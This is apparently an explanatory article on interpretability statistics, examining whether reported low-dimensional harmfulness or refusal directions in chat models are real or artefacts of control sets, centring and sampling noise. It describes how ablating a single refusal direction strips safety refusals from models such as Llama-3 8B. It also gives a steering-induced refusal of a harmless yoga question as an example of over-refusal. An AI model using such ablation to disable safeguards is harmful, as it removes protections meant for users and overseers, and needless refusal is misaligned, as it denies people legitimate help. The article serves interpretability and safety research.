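# Testing whether a low-dimensional harmfulness or refusal subspace belongs to the model or to the analysis

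## What does it mean to say that harmfulness or refusal is low-dimensional?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, turn text into long lists of numbers and transform those lists layer by layer. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, have looked for the numbers that mark a request as harmful or lead to a refusal. Many report that harmfulness, refusal, or the broader misbehaviour known as misalignment is "low-dimensional", meaning that one or a few of the thousands of directions in which the numbers can vary account for it. This may be true of the model, but the finding may also reflect how the researcher chose the prompts, averaged the numbers or searched through the layers. The published evidence does not always separate these two explanations.

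The idea is older than today's chat models. In *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) studied the language model BERT. They masked the offensive words in toxic sentences, took the difference between the model's vectors for the original and masked versions, and ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They reported that removing the resulting low-dimensional "toxic subspace" left almost no sentence vectors that counted as toxic.

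### Activations and directions

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, at every layer, it computes a vector of numbers, the activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 entries. The residual stream is the running vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream for token $i$ on entry to layer $l$, the layer adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and then the output of an MLP block, which works on each token alone:

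$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it, so what one layer adds along a direction can still be there many layers later. This is partly why researchers look for directions that represent concepts.

A three-dimensional example is enough to show the standard operations. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (4, 1, 5) and (4, 3, 5), and two harmless prompts produce (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1). The second coordinate, which might track topic, varies equally in both groups.

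The *difference in means* is the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one: (4, 2, 5) − (1, 2, 1) = (3, 0, 4). The topic coordinate cancels because it is 2 in both averages. The vector has length 5, so the unit vector along it is $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

*Steering* adds a vector to an activation in order to change behaviour. Adding (3, 0, 4) to the harmless activation (1, 1, 1) gives (4, 1, 5), which is exactly one of the harmful activations. *Ablation* removes the component of an activation that lies along a direction:

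$$x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

For (4, 1, 5) that component is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and subtracting 6.4 times $\hat{r}$ leaves (0.16, 1, −0.12). The harmless activation (1, 1, 1) has a component of 1.4, and ablation also leaves (0.16, 1, −0.12), so harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic now have identical activations.

Another way to get a direction is to train a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that tells the two groups apart. Researchers often treat its weight vector as the concept's direction. In the example above, the probe agrees with the difference in means, but the two can differ. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain that when an unrelated feature varies along a line that is not at right angles to the concept's direction, logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, tilts the weights to avoid interference from that feature. If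 the harmful activations in the example were (5, 3, 5) and (3, 1, 5) and the harmless ones were (2, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the means would be the same as before, so their difference would still be (3, 0, 4). But a fully trained probe would point along (1.5, −1.5, 4), about 25 degrees away. In experiments on true and false statements, Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate, but the difference in means had more effect on the model's output. Two studies can therefore report different "harmfulness directions" for the same model and prompts simply because they used different methods.

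### The 2024 refusal study

The present debate began with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They examined 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful instructions from existing collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. For each model, they computed the difference in means between the two sets at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They then kept the candidate that did best on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

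The researchers then ablated the direction on 100 harmful instructions from the benchmark JailbreakBench, to test whether the models needed it to refuse. They also steered with the direction on 100 harmless instructions, to test whether it was enough to cause refusal. They gave each reply a refusal score, based on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a safety score, from a separate model trained to detect harmful content. For Llama-3 8B Instruct, ablation lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. Steering made models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

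After the direction was removed, most models scored about as well as before on general knowledge and mathematics, though accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The result is hard to dismiss because an intervention that merely broke the model would not produce this pattern.

Arditi and colleagues were more careful about the direction's meaning than their title suggests. They called their work an "existence proof" of such a direction, and said that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or might not represent anything with a simple name. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later reported multi-dimensional cones in which every direction mediates refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for distinct categories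 of refusal. The number of directions needed may also depend on context. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), one direction could control safety refusals, but even five could not reliably control refusals that followed an instruction to refuse everything.

### One contrast gives one vector

None of this conflicts with the extraction step of the 2024 study, because that step could return only one direction per layer and token position. It takes a difference in means, subtracting one average from another, which gives a single vector whether the model has one mechanism for harmful requests, many, or none.

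A model could have two mechanisms, one that moves the activation to (4, 0, 0) for violent requests and another that moves it to (0, 4, 0) for fraudulent requests, while harmless prompts are at (0, 0, 0). If the harmful set is half violence and half fraud, the difference in means is (2, 2, 0), a single vector that matches neither mechanism. Randomly splitting the harmless prompts into two groups would also give a single vector, though a shorter one.

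Probes offer no escape. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from a model's vectors, proves that linear classifiers can extract nothing about a label exactly when all classes have the same average vector. ("Nothing" here means that no linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, the family that includes the standard training losses.) The theorem has an equivalent form in terms of covariance. If a fraction $p$ of the prompts are harmful, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the harmful and harmless averages, the covariance between the activation $X$ and the label $Z$ is

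$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = p(1-p)\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

With two classes, the difference between the class means is a single vector, so removing one direction is always enough to defeat linear probes on the data used to compute it. A researcher who sorts prompts into "harmful" and "harmless" has therefore set the number of directions to one before running the model. With $k$ classes, removing $k-1$ directions is always enough.

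Harmful prompts can remain distinguishable from harmless ones after ablation. In the two-mechanism model, ablating the direction of (2, 2, 0) leaves violent requests at (2, −2, 0) and fraudulent ones at (−2, 2, 0). Their average is now (0, 0, 0), the same as for harmless prompts, yet every harmful prompt still lies 2.8 units from the harmless ones. A classifier with a circular boundary will therefore separate them perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise points out that, for erasure in general, equal averages do not make the vectors independent of the label, and nonlinear predictors may still recover it.

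The strongest evidence in the 2024 study is therefore the pair of interventions. If refusal in Llama-3 8B had rested on two mechanisms like those in the example, removing their average might well have left many refusals in place, but almost none remained. This is good evidence that one direction is enough to switch refusal off in these tests, though it doesn't show whether other directions would have worked as well.

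### Counting directions in a set of vectors

To find more than one dimension, a researcher needs more than one vector, such as one per category of harm or one per prompt. The standard tool is then *singular value decomposition*. It takes a matrix with one vector per row and finds the direction along which the rows have the largest total squared length, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. The total squared length along the $k$th direction is $\sigma_k^2$, where $\sigma_k$ is the direction's singular value.

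In the first toy example, subtracting the harmless average, (1, 2, 1), from each harmful activation gives the rows (3, −1, 4) and (3, 1, 4). The top component points along (0.6, 0, 0.8) with $\sigma_1^2$ = 50, and the next points along (0, 1, 0) with $\sigma_2^2$ = 2, so the top component accounts for 96% of $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$.

The *effective rank* at a threshold $\tau$ is the number of components needed to reach that share of the total:

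$$K_\tau = \min\Big\{m : \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2} \ge \tau\Big\}$$

Here it is 1 at a threshold of 95% and 2 at 99%. The *participation ratio* needs no threshold. With $\lambda_k = \sigma_k^2$,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

which comes to 52² / (50² + 2²), or about 1.08. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count. If $D$ components are equally strong and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly $D$. Add one very weak component and the ratio barely changes, whereas the ordinary rank jumps to $D+1$.

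The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the squared singular values are 80 followed by twenty values of 1, for a total of 100. Reaching 95% takes the large component and fifteen of the small ones, so the effective rank is 16. At a threshold of 80%, it would be 1. The participation ratio is 100² / (80² + 20), or about 1.56. Both the 16 and the 1.56 are correct, but they differ because the 95% rule counts much of the long, weak tail and the participation ratio mostly ignores it. According to Chun and colleagues, a number of top components equal to the participation ratio typically explains only 70–80% of the variance.

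*Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) uses the ratio to avoid an arbitrary cut-off such as 95%. The ratio still involves a choice, because researchers can compute it with or without first subtracting the average vector, and the two results can differ. A dimension count is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the measure, any threshold, and whether the average vector was subtracted.

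### Three claims that share a word

Published statements that harmfulness or refusal is low-dimensional make at least three different claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

The **geometric claim** is that a set of extracted vectors has few large singular values. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained one linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams. They stacked the 55 weight vectors and found an effective rank of 1 at the 95% threshold in every layer but one. The measured dimension depends on the set of vectors as much as on the model. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), it takes substantially more components to explain 80% of the variance in activations behind over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) than in those behind refusals of harmful requests.

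The **control claim** is that a few directions are enough to switch a behaviour on and off. In their 2026 work on refusal, Wang and colleagues call a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if control, under both steering and ablation, improves as the number of directions grows to $t$ and then levels off. A reply counts as a success only if it stays coherent. The definition sets $t$ as the smallest number of directions that is enough, so many different sets of $t$ directions could satisfy it. On one of their two models, three extraction methods produced distinct directions that controlled safety refusals about equally well.

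The **training claim**, which concerns the difference between two models, is that safety training changed activations along few directions. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, ran the same harmful prompts through a chat model and the base model it was trained from, subtracted one activation from the other for each prompt, and computed the effective rank of the resulting matrix. With prompt formatting matched, 12 to 17 components out of more than 3,500 captured 95% of the change in three model families. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) instead fits a linear map from activations before safety training to activations after it, then decomposes the difference between that map and the identity map.

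It is tempting to let evidence for one of these claims stand in for another, but the same studies show them coming apart.

A subspace can have few dimensions without giving control over the model's behavior. When Shah and colleagues ablated all 55 of their directions, the share of safe replies to 100 harmful prompts went from 0.89 to 0.91, a difference of two prompts. New probes trained after the removal of the old probe directions still classified harmful text accurately, which means that much of the information lay outside those directions. Shah and colleagues intervened at only five layers, which limits what the null ablation result shows. Steering along the dominant direction, however, cut the success rate of one automated attack from 0.94 to 0.5.

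One direction can be enough to control refusal even when a geometric count of dimensions is high. Joad and colleagues extracted refusal directions from eleven sets of prompts, covering dangerous requests, unanswerable ones and several kinds in between. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Eleven unit vectors with every pairwise cosine at 0.5 would have an effective rank of 10 at the 95% threshold and a participation ratio of about 3. Yet steering along any one of the eleven extracted directions had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals.

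The claim about training is also separate from the claim about control. Nakamura ablated the singular directions of the Llama matrix one at a time. Removing the strongest lowered the refusal rate from 0.97 to 0.84, but removing the second strongest gave a rate of 0.99, so a large share of what training changed had no visible effect on refusal. We should also expect few components in general, since contrasts unrelated to safety, such as English against French, gave effective ranks only two to three times as high. The measurement covers what the model writes to the residual stream, so a complicated computation spread across the network will look low-dimensional if its output lies in a small subspace.

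Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal directions of chat models in the corresponding base models, which do not refuse harmful requests. In the four models they compared, harmful prompts already produced activations aligned with the chat model's refusal direction, and harmless prompts did not. Safety training seems to have connected an existing direction to a new behaviour, so the direction that controls refusal need not be one along which training moved the activations.

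## How can an analysis produce one dominant direction on its own?

A low dimension count is easy to get by accident. To turn prompts into vectors, a researcher picks a control set, contrasts every harmful group with it, and decides whether to subtract the average of the resulting vectors before decomposing them. These choices can give the vectors a large shared component regardless of how the model handles harmful requests, and a singular value decomposition will put that component first. The study by Shah and colleagues, which found an effective rank of 1 at the 95% threshold for 55 kinds of harm, is a good example because its design is simple and its result is extreme.

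### Fifty-five probes and one source of safe prompts

Shah and colleagues took harmful prompts from CategoricalHarmfulQA, which sorts harmful questions into broad categories and then into 55 subcategories of ten questions each. They trained each probe to separate one subcategory from harmless Alpaca prompts, mainly using the output of the attention block. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a model from the Qwen family, and in both, the effective rank of the 55 weight vectors fell quickly to 1 as they lowered the threshold.

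All 55 groups are harmful and Alpaca is not, so the direction the probes share could represent harmfulness. But the 55 groups also come from one collection and share a style. They are questions, whereas many Alpaca prompts are commands to write, edit or list something. A probe is trained only to separate the two sets, so it can use any cue that does so, and a cue that separates one subcategory from Alpaca will probably separate the other 54 as well. The Qwen result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because that model was given the same prompts, with the same differences between datasets.

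Sampling noise could also give the probes a shared component. If all 55 used the same Alpaca prompts, the noise in that sample would affect every weight vector. A short calculation shows how large this effect can be.

### Noise from a shared control set

Suppose that three groups of prompts, A, B and C, come from the same source, so that only chance distinguishes them, and that C is the control for both A and B. Let $T$ be the total variance of the activations, meaning the average squared distance of one activation from the overall average. The average of $n$ activations then misses the overall average by a squared distance of about $T/n$. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are these errors for the three groups, the two difference-in-means vectors are $a - c$ and $b - c$, and their dot product is

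$$(a-c)\cdot(b-c) = a\cdot b - a\cdot c - b\cdot c + \lVert c\rVert^2$$

The groups are independent, so the first three terms average zero. The last one averages $T/n_C$, because the same error $c$ appears in both vectors. The squared length of $a-c$ averages $T/n_A + T/n_C$. If A and B are the same size, dividing the first figure by the second gives

$$\cos \approx \frac{T/n_C}{T/n_A + T/n_C} = \frac{n_A}{n_A+n_C}$$

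For groups of equal size this is 1/2, an angle of 60 degrees. Two unrelated random vectors with 4,096 entries would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a researcher who expects that baseline would mistake 0.5 for strong evidence of a common mechanism, even though this example has no mechanism and no difference between the groups.

The approximation works well when the variance is spread over many directions, because the lengths of the vectors then hardly vary. It fails in one dimension, where the cosine can only be 1 or −1 and averages 1/3 for normally distributed data with equal groups.

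Enlarging only the control set lowers the expected cosine. With ten prompts in each group it is 0.5, but with ten harmful prompts per group and 100 safe ones it falls to 10/110, or about 0.09. Enlarging every group equally leaves it unchanged, even at a thousand prompts each, because the errors shrink together.

Statisticians know this problem from medical and agricultural trials, and in 1955 Charles Dunnett developed a test for comparing several treatments with a single control. It also occurs elsewhere in machine learning. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports that the errors in two scores for training examples had a correlation of +0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. The usual correction for noisy measurements cannot remove this kind of bias, so the remedy is to compute the scores from different runs. The equivalent here is to give each category of harm its own safe prompts.

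The formula applies to differences in means. Probe weights don't follow such a simple rule, but control prompts affect them in much the same way. If a probe starts from zero weights and learns by gradient descent, its final weights are a weighted sum of its training activations, in which harmful prompts count positively and safe ones negatively. With equal groups, its first step points exactly along the difference in means. If all 55 probes instead start from the same random weights, they also share the part of those weights that lies at right angles to all their training activations. Gradient descent never changes that part unless the training includes a penalty that shrinks the weights.

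### How similar do 55 vectors have to be?

A cosine of 0.5 is high, but it is not enough for an effective rank of 1. Take $k$ vectors of length 1, with the same cosine $r$ between every pair. The squared singular values of the stack are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products, which has 1 on the diagonal and $r$ everywhere else:

$$G = (1-r)\,I + r\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The largest eigenvalue is $1 + (k-1)r$, and it belongs to the direction of the average vector. The other $k-1$ eigenvalues all equal $1-r$. Since they add up to $k$, the top component's share of the total is

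$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

For 55 vectors, this gives:

| Cosine between every pair | Share of top component | Effective rank at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 53 |
| 0.09 | 10.7% | 52 |
| 0.5 | 50.9% | 50 |
| 0.9 | 90.2% | 28 |
| 0.95 | 95.1% | 1 |

At a cosine of 0.5, the top component is 56 times as large as any other. A chart of the components would look one-dimensional, and the participation ratio would be only 3.8, but reaching 95% would still take 50 components. Noise from a shared control set alone therefore cannot explain Shah and colleagues' result. For vectors of equal length and equal cosine, an effective rank of 1 requires a cosine of about 0.95.

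Unequal vector lengths can also produce one dominant direction. If one weight vector were 33 times as long as each of the other 54, it would account for 95% of the total squared length, even if all the vectors were at right angles to each other. Scaling each vector to length 1 before the decomposition rules this out.

### A real difference between the datasets

A cosine of 0.95 calls for something systematic. Suppose that each category's vector is the sum of a part $s$ that all the categories share and a part $h_i$ of its own, and that these parts are all at right angles, with the $h_i$ equally long. Then

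$$\cos = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert h_i\rVert^2}$$

This reaches 0.95 when $s$ is about 4.4 times as long as $h_i$. Having only ten harmful prompts adds noise to $h_i$, which makes the condition harder to meet, so the difference from Alpaca that the 55 groups share must be large. That difference could be harm, question form, prompt length, vocabulary or a mixture of these, and the singular values would be the same in each case. Giving every category its own Alpaca prompts would remove the shared noise but leave $s$ unchanged.

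Biologists have met both effects at once. In a common kind of experiment, they switch genes on or off in different groups of cells, measure the activity of thousands of genes, and subtract the average profile of untreated cells. Models built to predict such changes repeatedly did worse than a trivial rule that always guesses the average of all the treated cells. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this to the control. The researchers simulated 10,000 datasets and checked which properties went with a high score for the trivial rule, where the score was the correlation between predicted and actual changes from the control. The score rose with the size of a systematic offset between the control cells and all the others (a correlation of 0.54) and with the number of cells in each treated group (0.28), and it fell as the number of control cells grew (−0.48).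 The expression $n_A/(n_A+n_C)$ also rises with the size of the treated group and falls with the size of the control group. Mejia and colleagues recommend measuring each group's change from the average of all treated groups, and the trivial rule no longer scored well on their new measures.

For language models, the best evidence of a dataset effect comes from an untrained network. In a 2026 report on the open model Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace compared seven categories of harm with a fixed set of Alpaca prompts. Their design was close to that of Shah and colleagues, but they used differences in means and 1,000 training prompts per category, and they repeated the measurement at 39 points in training. Some of the pattern of similarities between the seven directions was already present at the first point, when the weights were still random. A network with random weights has no concept of harm,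 so this part of the pattern must come from the prompts. Maruyama and Pace suggest that shared words or sentence structure could explain it.

However, their seven directions did not merge into one. Violence, financial crime, drugs and non-violent crime formed a fairly tight cluster, while privacy violations stayed well apart from the rest throughout training. Using Alpaca as the contrast for every direction evidently doesn't force them together. The two studies differ in their harmful prompts, their extraction methods and the part of the network they examine, and any of these might explain the much lower rank that Shah and colleagues found.

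### What centring removes

Principal component analysis subtracts the average vector first, but a plain singular value decomposition doesn't. Their results can differ greatly when the vectors have a large part in common.

Suppose four categories of harm give the difference vectors (6, 1, 0), (6, −1, 0), (6, 0, 1) and (6, 0, −1). The first coordinate reflects whether a prompt is a question or a command, and the other two reflect the kind of harm. Without centring, the squared singular values are 144, 2 and 2. The first component points along (1, 0, 0) and holds 97% of the total, so the effective rank at the 95% threshold is 1. A researcher could label this component "harmfulness", although it only separates questions from commands.

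The average of the four vectors is (6, 0, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), whose squared singular values are 2, 2 and 0. The effective rank is now 2, and both remaining components concern harm.

The general rule is that centring $n$ vectors lowers the total squared length by exactly $n$ times the squared length of their average, as Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, proves. In the example that is 4 × 36 = 144. Honeine also proves that each centred value lies between two neighbouring uncentred ones:

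$$\lambda_{j+1} \le \lambda_j^{\text{centred}} \le \lambda_j$$

Centring therefore never enlarges a component. The effective rank can still rise sharply, because it depends on each component's share of the total, and the total is now much smaller.

A rule of thumb holds that the first uncentred component is simply the average direction. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, give a condition under which this is nearly true. The first component lies within an angle $\theta$ of the average $\bar{x}$ if

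$$\lVert \bar{x}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\bar\sigma_{\max}^2 - \bar\sigma_{\min}^2}{n\,\sin^2\theta}$$

where $\bar\sigma_{\max}$ and $\bar\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values after centring. For the four vectors above, the condition guarantees an angle of at most 7 degrees, and the true angle is zero. When the average is short compared with the spread of the vectors, there is no such guarantee, and the first component may be a blend of the average and the main way in which the vectors differ.

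Centring changes the effective rank of the 55 vectors in the table even more, from 1 to 52. Every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.95, so one direction dominates before centring, and the 54 components that remain afterwards are all equally strong. Either figure alone gives an incomplete picture of the data.

The uncentred rank depends mostly on what the categories have in common compared with Alpaca, and the centred rank depends on how they differ from each other. If a model has a single direction for harm, every category will share it, and centring will remove it along with the effect of question form. A high centred rank is therefore not evidence against a common harmfulness direction. A low uncentred rank does not prove that one exists, either. The choice of whether to centre also arises for the activation shifts between base and chat models that Nakamura measured.

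### The other evidence on the 55 probes

Shah and colleagues did more than count dimensions, and some of their other measurements bear on what the common direction represents.

The Llama probes had a mean accuracy of about 0.9 on test data from the same sources as the training data, with little variation between subcategories, but 0.65 on other datasets. A direction that represented harm in general should have transferred better. The out-of-distribution test for Qwen combined harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy tended to be high on GSM8K but varied greatly between layers on HarmBench. A probe that classified almost everything unfamiliar as safe would do well on GSM8K without detecting harm.

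Even the figure of 0.9 depends on how the researchers divided the data. Ten questions contain perhaps 150 tokens. If each token counts as an example and the split is random, tokens from the same question end up in both the training and test sets, and the score will be too high. Splitting by question avoids this but leaves only a few harmful questions per subcategory for testing.

The probes also reacted to individual words. A sentence about a chef sharpening "cooking weapons" got a harm score of 0.92 at the word "weapons", and one about a documentary on Prohibition got 0.88 at "illegal". Shah and colleagues attribute these errors to surface-level associations.

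They then tested whether the 55 vectors fell into groups that matched the dataset's broad categories of harm. They clustered the vectors at each layer with K-means and compared the clusters with the categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. The average was 0.0003 and the highest value in any layer was 0.072. A large common part can't have hidden the groups, at least if the vectors are about equally long, because K-means depends only on the distances between vectors, and adding the same vector to all of them leaves those distances unchanged. Either the model doesn't organise harm the way the dataset does, or ten questions are too few to show that it does. Both explanations are compatible with a single harm direction, but the result weakens the claim that the 55 directions are individually interpretable.

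After removing the original directions, Shah and colleagues trained new probes, which had a mean accuracy of about 0.87. In Qwen, the effective rank of the new vectors dropped to 1 much as it had for the original ones, though at lower thresholds than in Llama. If harm occupied one direction and the first round had removed it, the new probes should have had little in common. Another common direction makes sense if the two datasets differ in many ways. The result isn't conclusive, because removing a probe's weight vector doesn't always remove the whole difference between the class averages, and the new probes may rely on what remained.

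Ablation had no clear effect. In the main experiment, it raised the number of safe replies by only two in 100. With probes trained on the residual stream, removing the whole subspace raised the share of safe replies to harmful prompts from 0.89 to 0.94, and removing only the dominant direction raised it to 0.92. In Qwen, removing the whole subspace raised the share from 0.92 to 0.94, and removing the dominant direction did not change it. With 100 prompts and a true rate near 0.9, the standard error of a single score is about 0.03, so all of these differences could be due to chance. Ablating the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues had a far larger effect.

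The best evidence that the dominant direction is related to harm comes from steering, which nearly halved the success rate of an automated attack on Llama. On Qwen, the same attack succeeded every time, with or without steering. Shah and colleagues suggest that Llama may have a stronger concept of harmfulness, which could explain the difference. Both models had a very low effective rank, so the rank did not predict whether the direction would control behaviour. Steering Llama with the dominant direction from the residual-stream probes also did not consistently improve results.

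A vector that is half harm and half question form would still push the model along the harm part, so the Llama result does not require a pure harm direction. The directions that Maruyama and Pace extracted are probably mixtures of this kind, and those from the later stages of training could still raise refusal rates sharply. The dominant direction in Llama probably contains something relevant to safety, but how much of the 95% this accounts for is unknown.

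### A placebo with benign topics

A simple experiment would do much to settle the question. The researcher would replace the harmful questions with harmless ones from a dataset other than Alpaca, covering 55 ordinary topics such as gardening, train travel or bread. Each topic would have ten questions, similar in length and form to the harmful ones. The researcher would then train one probe per topic against the same Alpaca prompts, using the same layers and starting weights, and decompose the weight vectors in the same way. These probes would not have harm in common, so any dominant direction would come from the difference between datasets or from the analysis.

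If the benign topics also had an effective rank of 1, the rank found for the harmful ones would not be evidence about harm. If the benign topics needed dozens of components, the harmful categories would have something in common that ordinary topics lack, and the original interpretation would be much stronger. It would be better to use several benign datasets, since any single one might be unusually similar to Alpaca or unusually different from it.

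The comparison should use the full set of singular values as well as the rank. Suppose that the vectors for harmful topics share 4 units of question form and 4 units of harm, at right angles, while those for benign topics share only the 4 units of question form. Every vector also has 1 unit of its own. The top component then holds 97.0% of the total for the harmful set and 94.2% for the benign set. The shares are close, but the effective ranks at the 95% threshold are 1 and 9. The angle between the two top components is more informative. It is about 45 degrees here because half of the squared length of the harmful set's common part comes from question form rather than harm. The researcher could then remove the benign direction from the harmful vectors and check whether the remainder still steers the model.

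Shuffling the labels "harmful" and "safe" cannot replace this experiment. Maruyama and Pace shuffled them 20 times and got a mean score of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Shuffling mixes the two datasets, which removes the difference in style along with the difference in harm, so the real labels will score higher than shuffled ones whichever difference is responsible.

In the closest published experiment, *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations to separate harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts, but did not test ranks. GPT-4o then rewrote the harmful prompts with harmless content and the same sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and harmful prompts from the benchmark AdvBench, the classifier was 99.5% accurate on the original data but recognised only 20.6% of the rewritten prompts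 as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of those harmless prompts, the classifier recognised 96.0% of them as harmless.

The classifiers thus labeled most of the rewritten prompts harmful because of their wording. Their training data contained no harmless prompts in that form, so training did not discourage them from relying on it. The model may well represent harm separately from phrasing, but a contrast with Alpaca does not isolate that representation. The experiment also does not show what the rank would be for many benign topics, which only the placebo can measure.

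The rewritten prompts could also replace Alpaca as the control set. Each of the 55 groups of harmful questions would then have its own harmless counterpart with the same structure, so the subtraction would cancel much of the effect of sentence form. Using separate control groups would also remove the noise that the categories share. If the 55 vectors still had an effective rank of 1, neither question form nor a shared sample of safe prompts could be the reason.

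## How can sampling noise make one direction look like several?

Each difference in means is estimated from a limited number of prompts, so two estimates of the same direction never match exactly. Errors in a shared control set make unrelated directions look alike, but errors that two estimates do not share can make one direction look like two. A researcher who expects a cosine of 1 and finds 0.6 may report two mechanisms where the model has one.

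### The noise ceiling

Suppose a researcher estimates one direction twice, each time from $n$ new harmful prompts and $n$ new harmless prompts. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the harmful and harmless averages, and let $T$ be the total variance within each class. The error in each class average has a squared length of about $T/n$, so the error in each estimate of $\delta$ has a squared length of about $2T/n$.

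The two errors are independent, so the dot product of the two estimates averages $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The squared length of each estimate averages $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2T/n$. Writing $r$ for $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/T$ and dividing gives the expected cosine:

$$\cos \approx \frac{r}{r + 2/n}$$

This is the noise ceiling, the highest cosine to expect even when both estimates have the same true direction. If both estimates use the same harmless prompts, their shared error adds $T/n$ to the dot product, and the cosine becomes $(r+1/n)/(r+2/n)$. If there is no true difference, $r$ is zero and the cosine falls to 1/2, as in the earlier calculation for equal groups.

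The table shows both cosines for $r$ = 0.1. The last column gives the effective rank of eleven independent estimates of one direction, each scaled to length 1, at the 95% threshold and without centring.

| Prompts per class | Cosine, separate controls | Cosine, same controls | Effective rank of 11 estimates (separate controls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 11 |
| 32 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 10 |
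| 100 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 8 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 5 |

With 32 prompts per class, a single direction looks like ten. The effective rank would fall to 1 only with about 350 prompts per class.

Collecting more harmless prompts reduces only part of the sampling noise. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that when the concept examples (here, the harmful prompts) are fixed and only the control examples (the harmless prompts) are random, the variance of a difference in means is inversely proportional to the number of controls. But a set of 32 harmful prompts also contributes sampling error, which adding harmless prompts doesn't reduce. With $r$ = 0.1 and unlimited harmless prompts, two estimates from different sets of 32 harmful prompts would have a cosine of only 0.76.

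### Measuring the ceiling

The value of $r$ depends on the model, the layer and the prompts, so researchers have to measure the ceiling. The usual method is split-half reliability: divide the prompts at random into two halves, estimate the direction in each, and take the cosine between them. Each half has only $n/2$ prompts per class, so this cosine, $c_{1/2}$, is lower than the ceiling for the full sample. Putting $n/2$ into the formula above and rearranging gives

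$$c = \frac{2\,c_{1/2}}{1 + c_{1/2}}$$

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula. With $r$ = 0.1 and 32 prompts per class, the two halves would have a cosine of 0.44, which the formula converts to the 0.62 in the table.

The ceilings also allow a correction. If two directions have a true cosine $\rho$ and ceilings $c_1$ and $c_2$, and their errors are independent, then

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho\,\sqrt{c_1 c_2}$$

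An observed cosine of 0.5 implies a true cosine of about 0.81 if both ceilings are 0.62, but only 0.52 if both are 0.96. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the same two formulas to correlations. It measures which test questions a model answers differently when irrelevant text is added, and finds almost no correlation between models. On one benchmark, each model's pattern had a reliability of at least 0.75, so noise could not have hidden a strong correlation.

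The correction works only if each direction has its own control prompts. In the table, two estimates of one direction that share control prompts have a cosine of 0.81. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.62 gives 1.31, which is above the maximum of 1 for a cosine.

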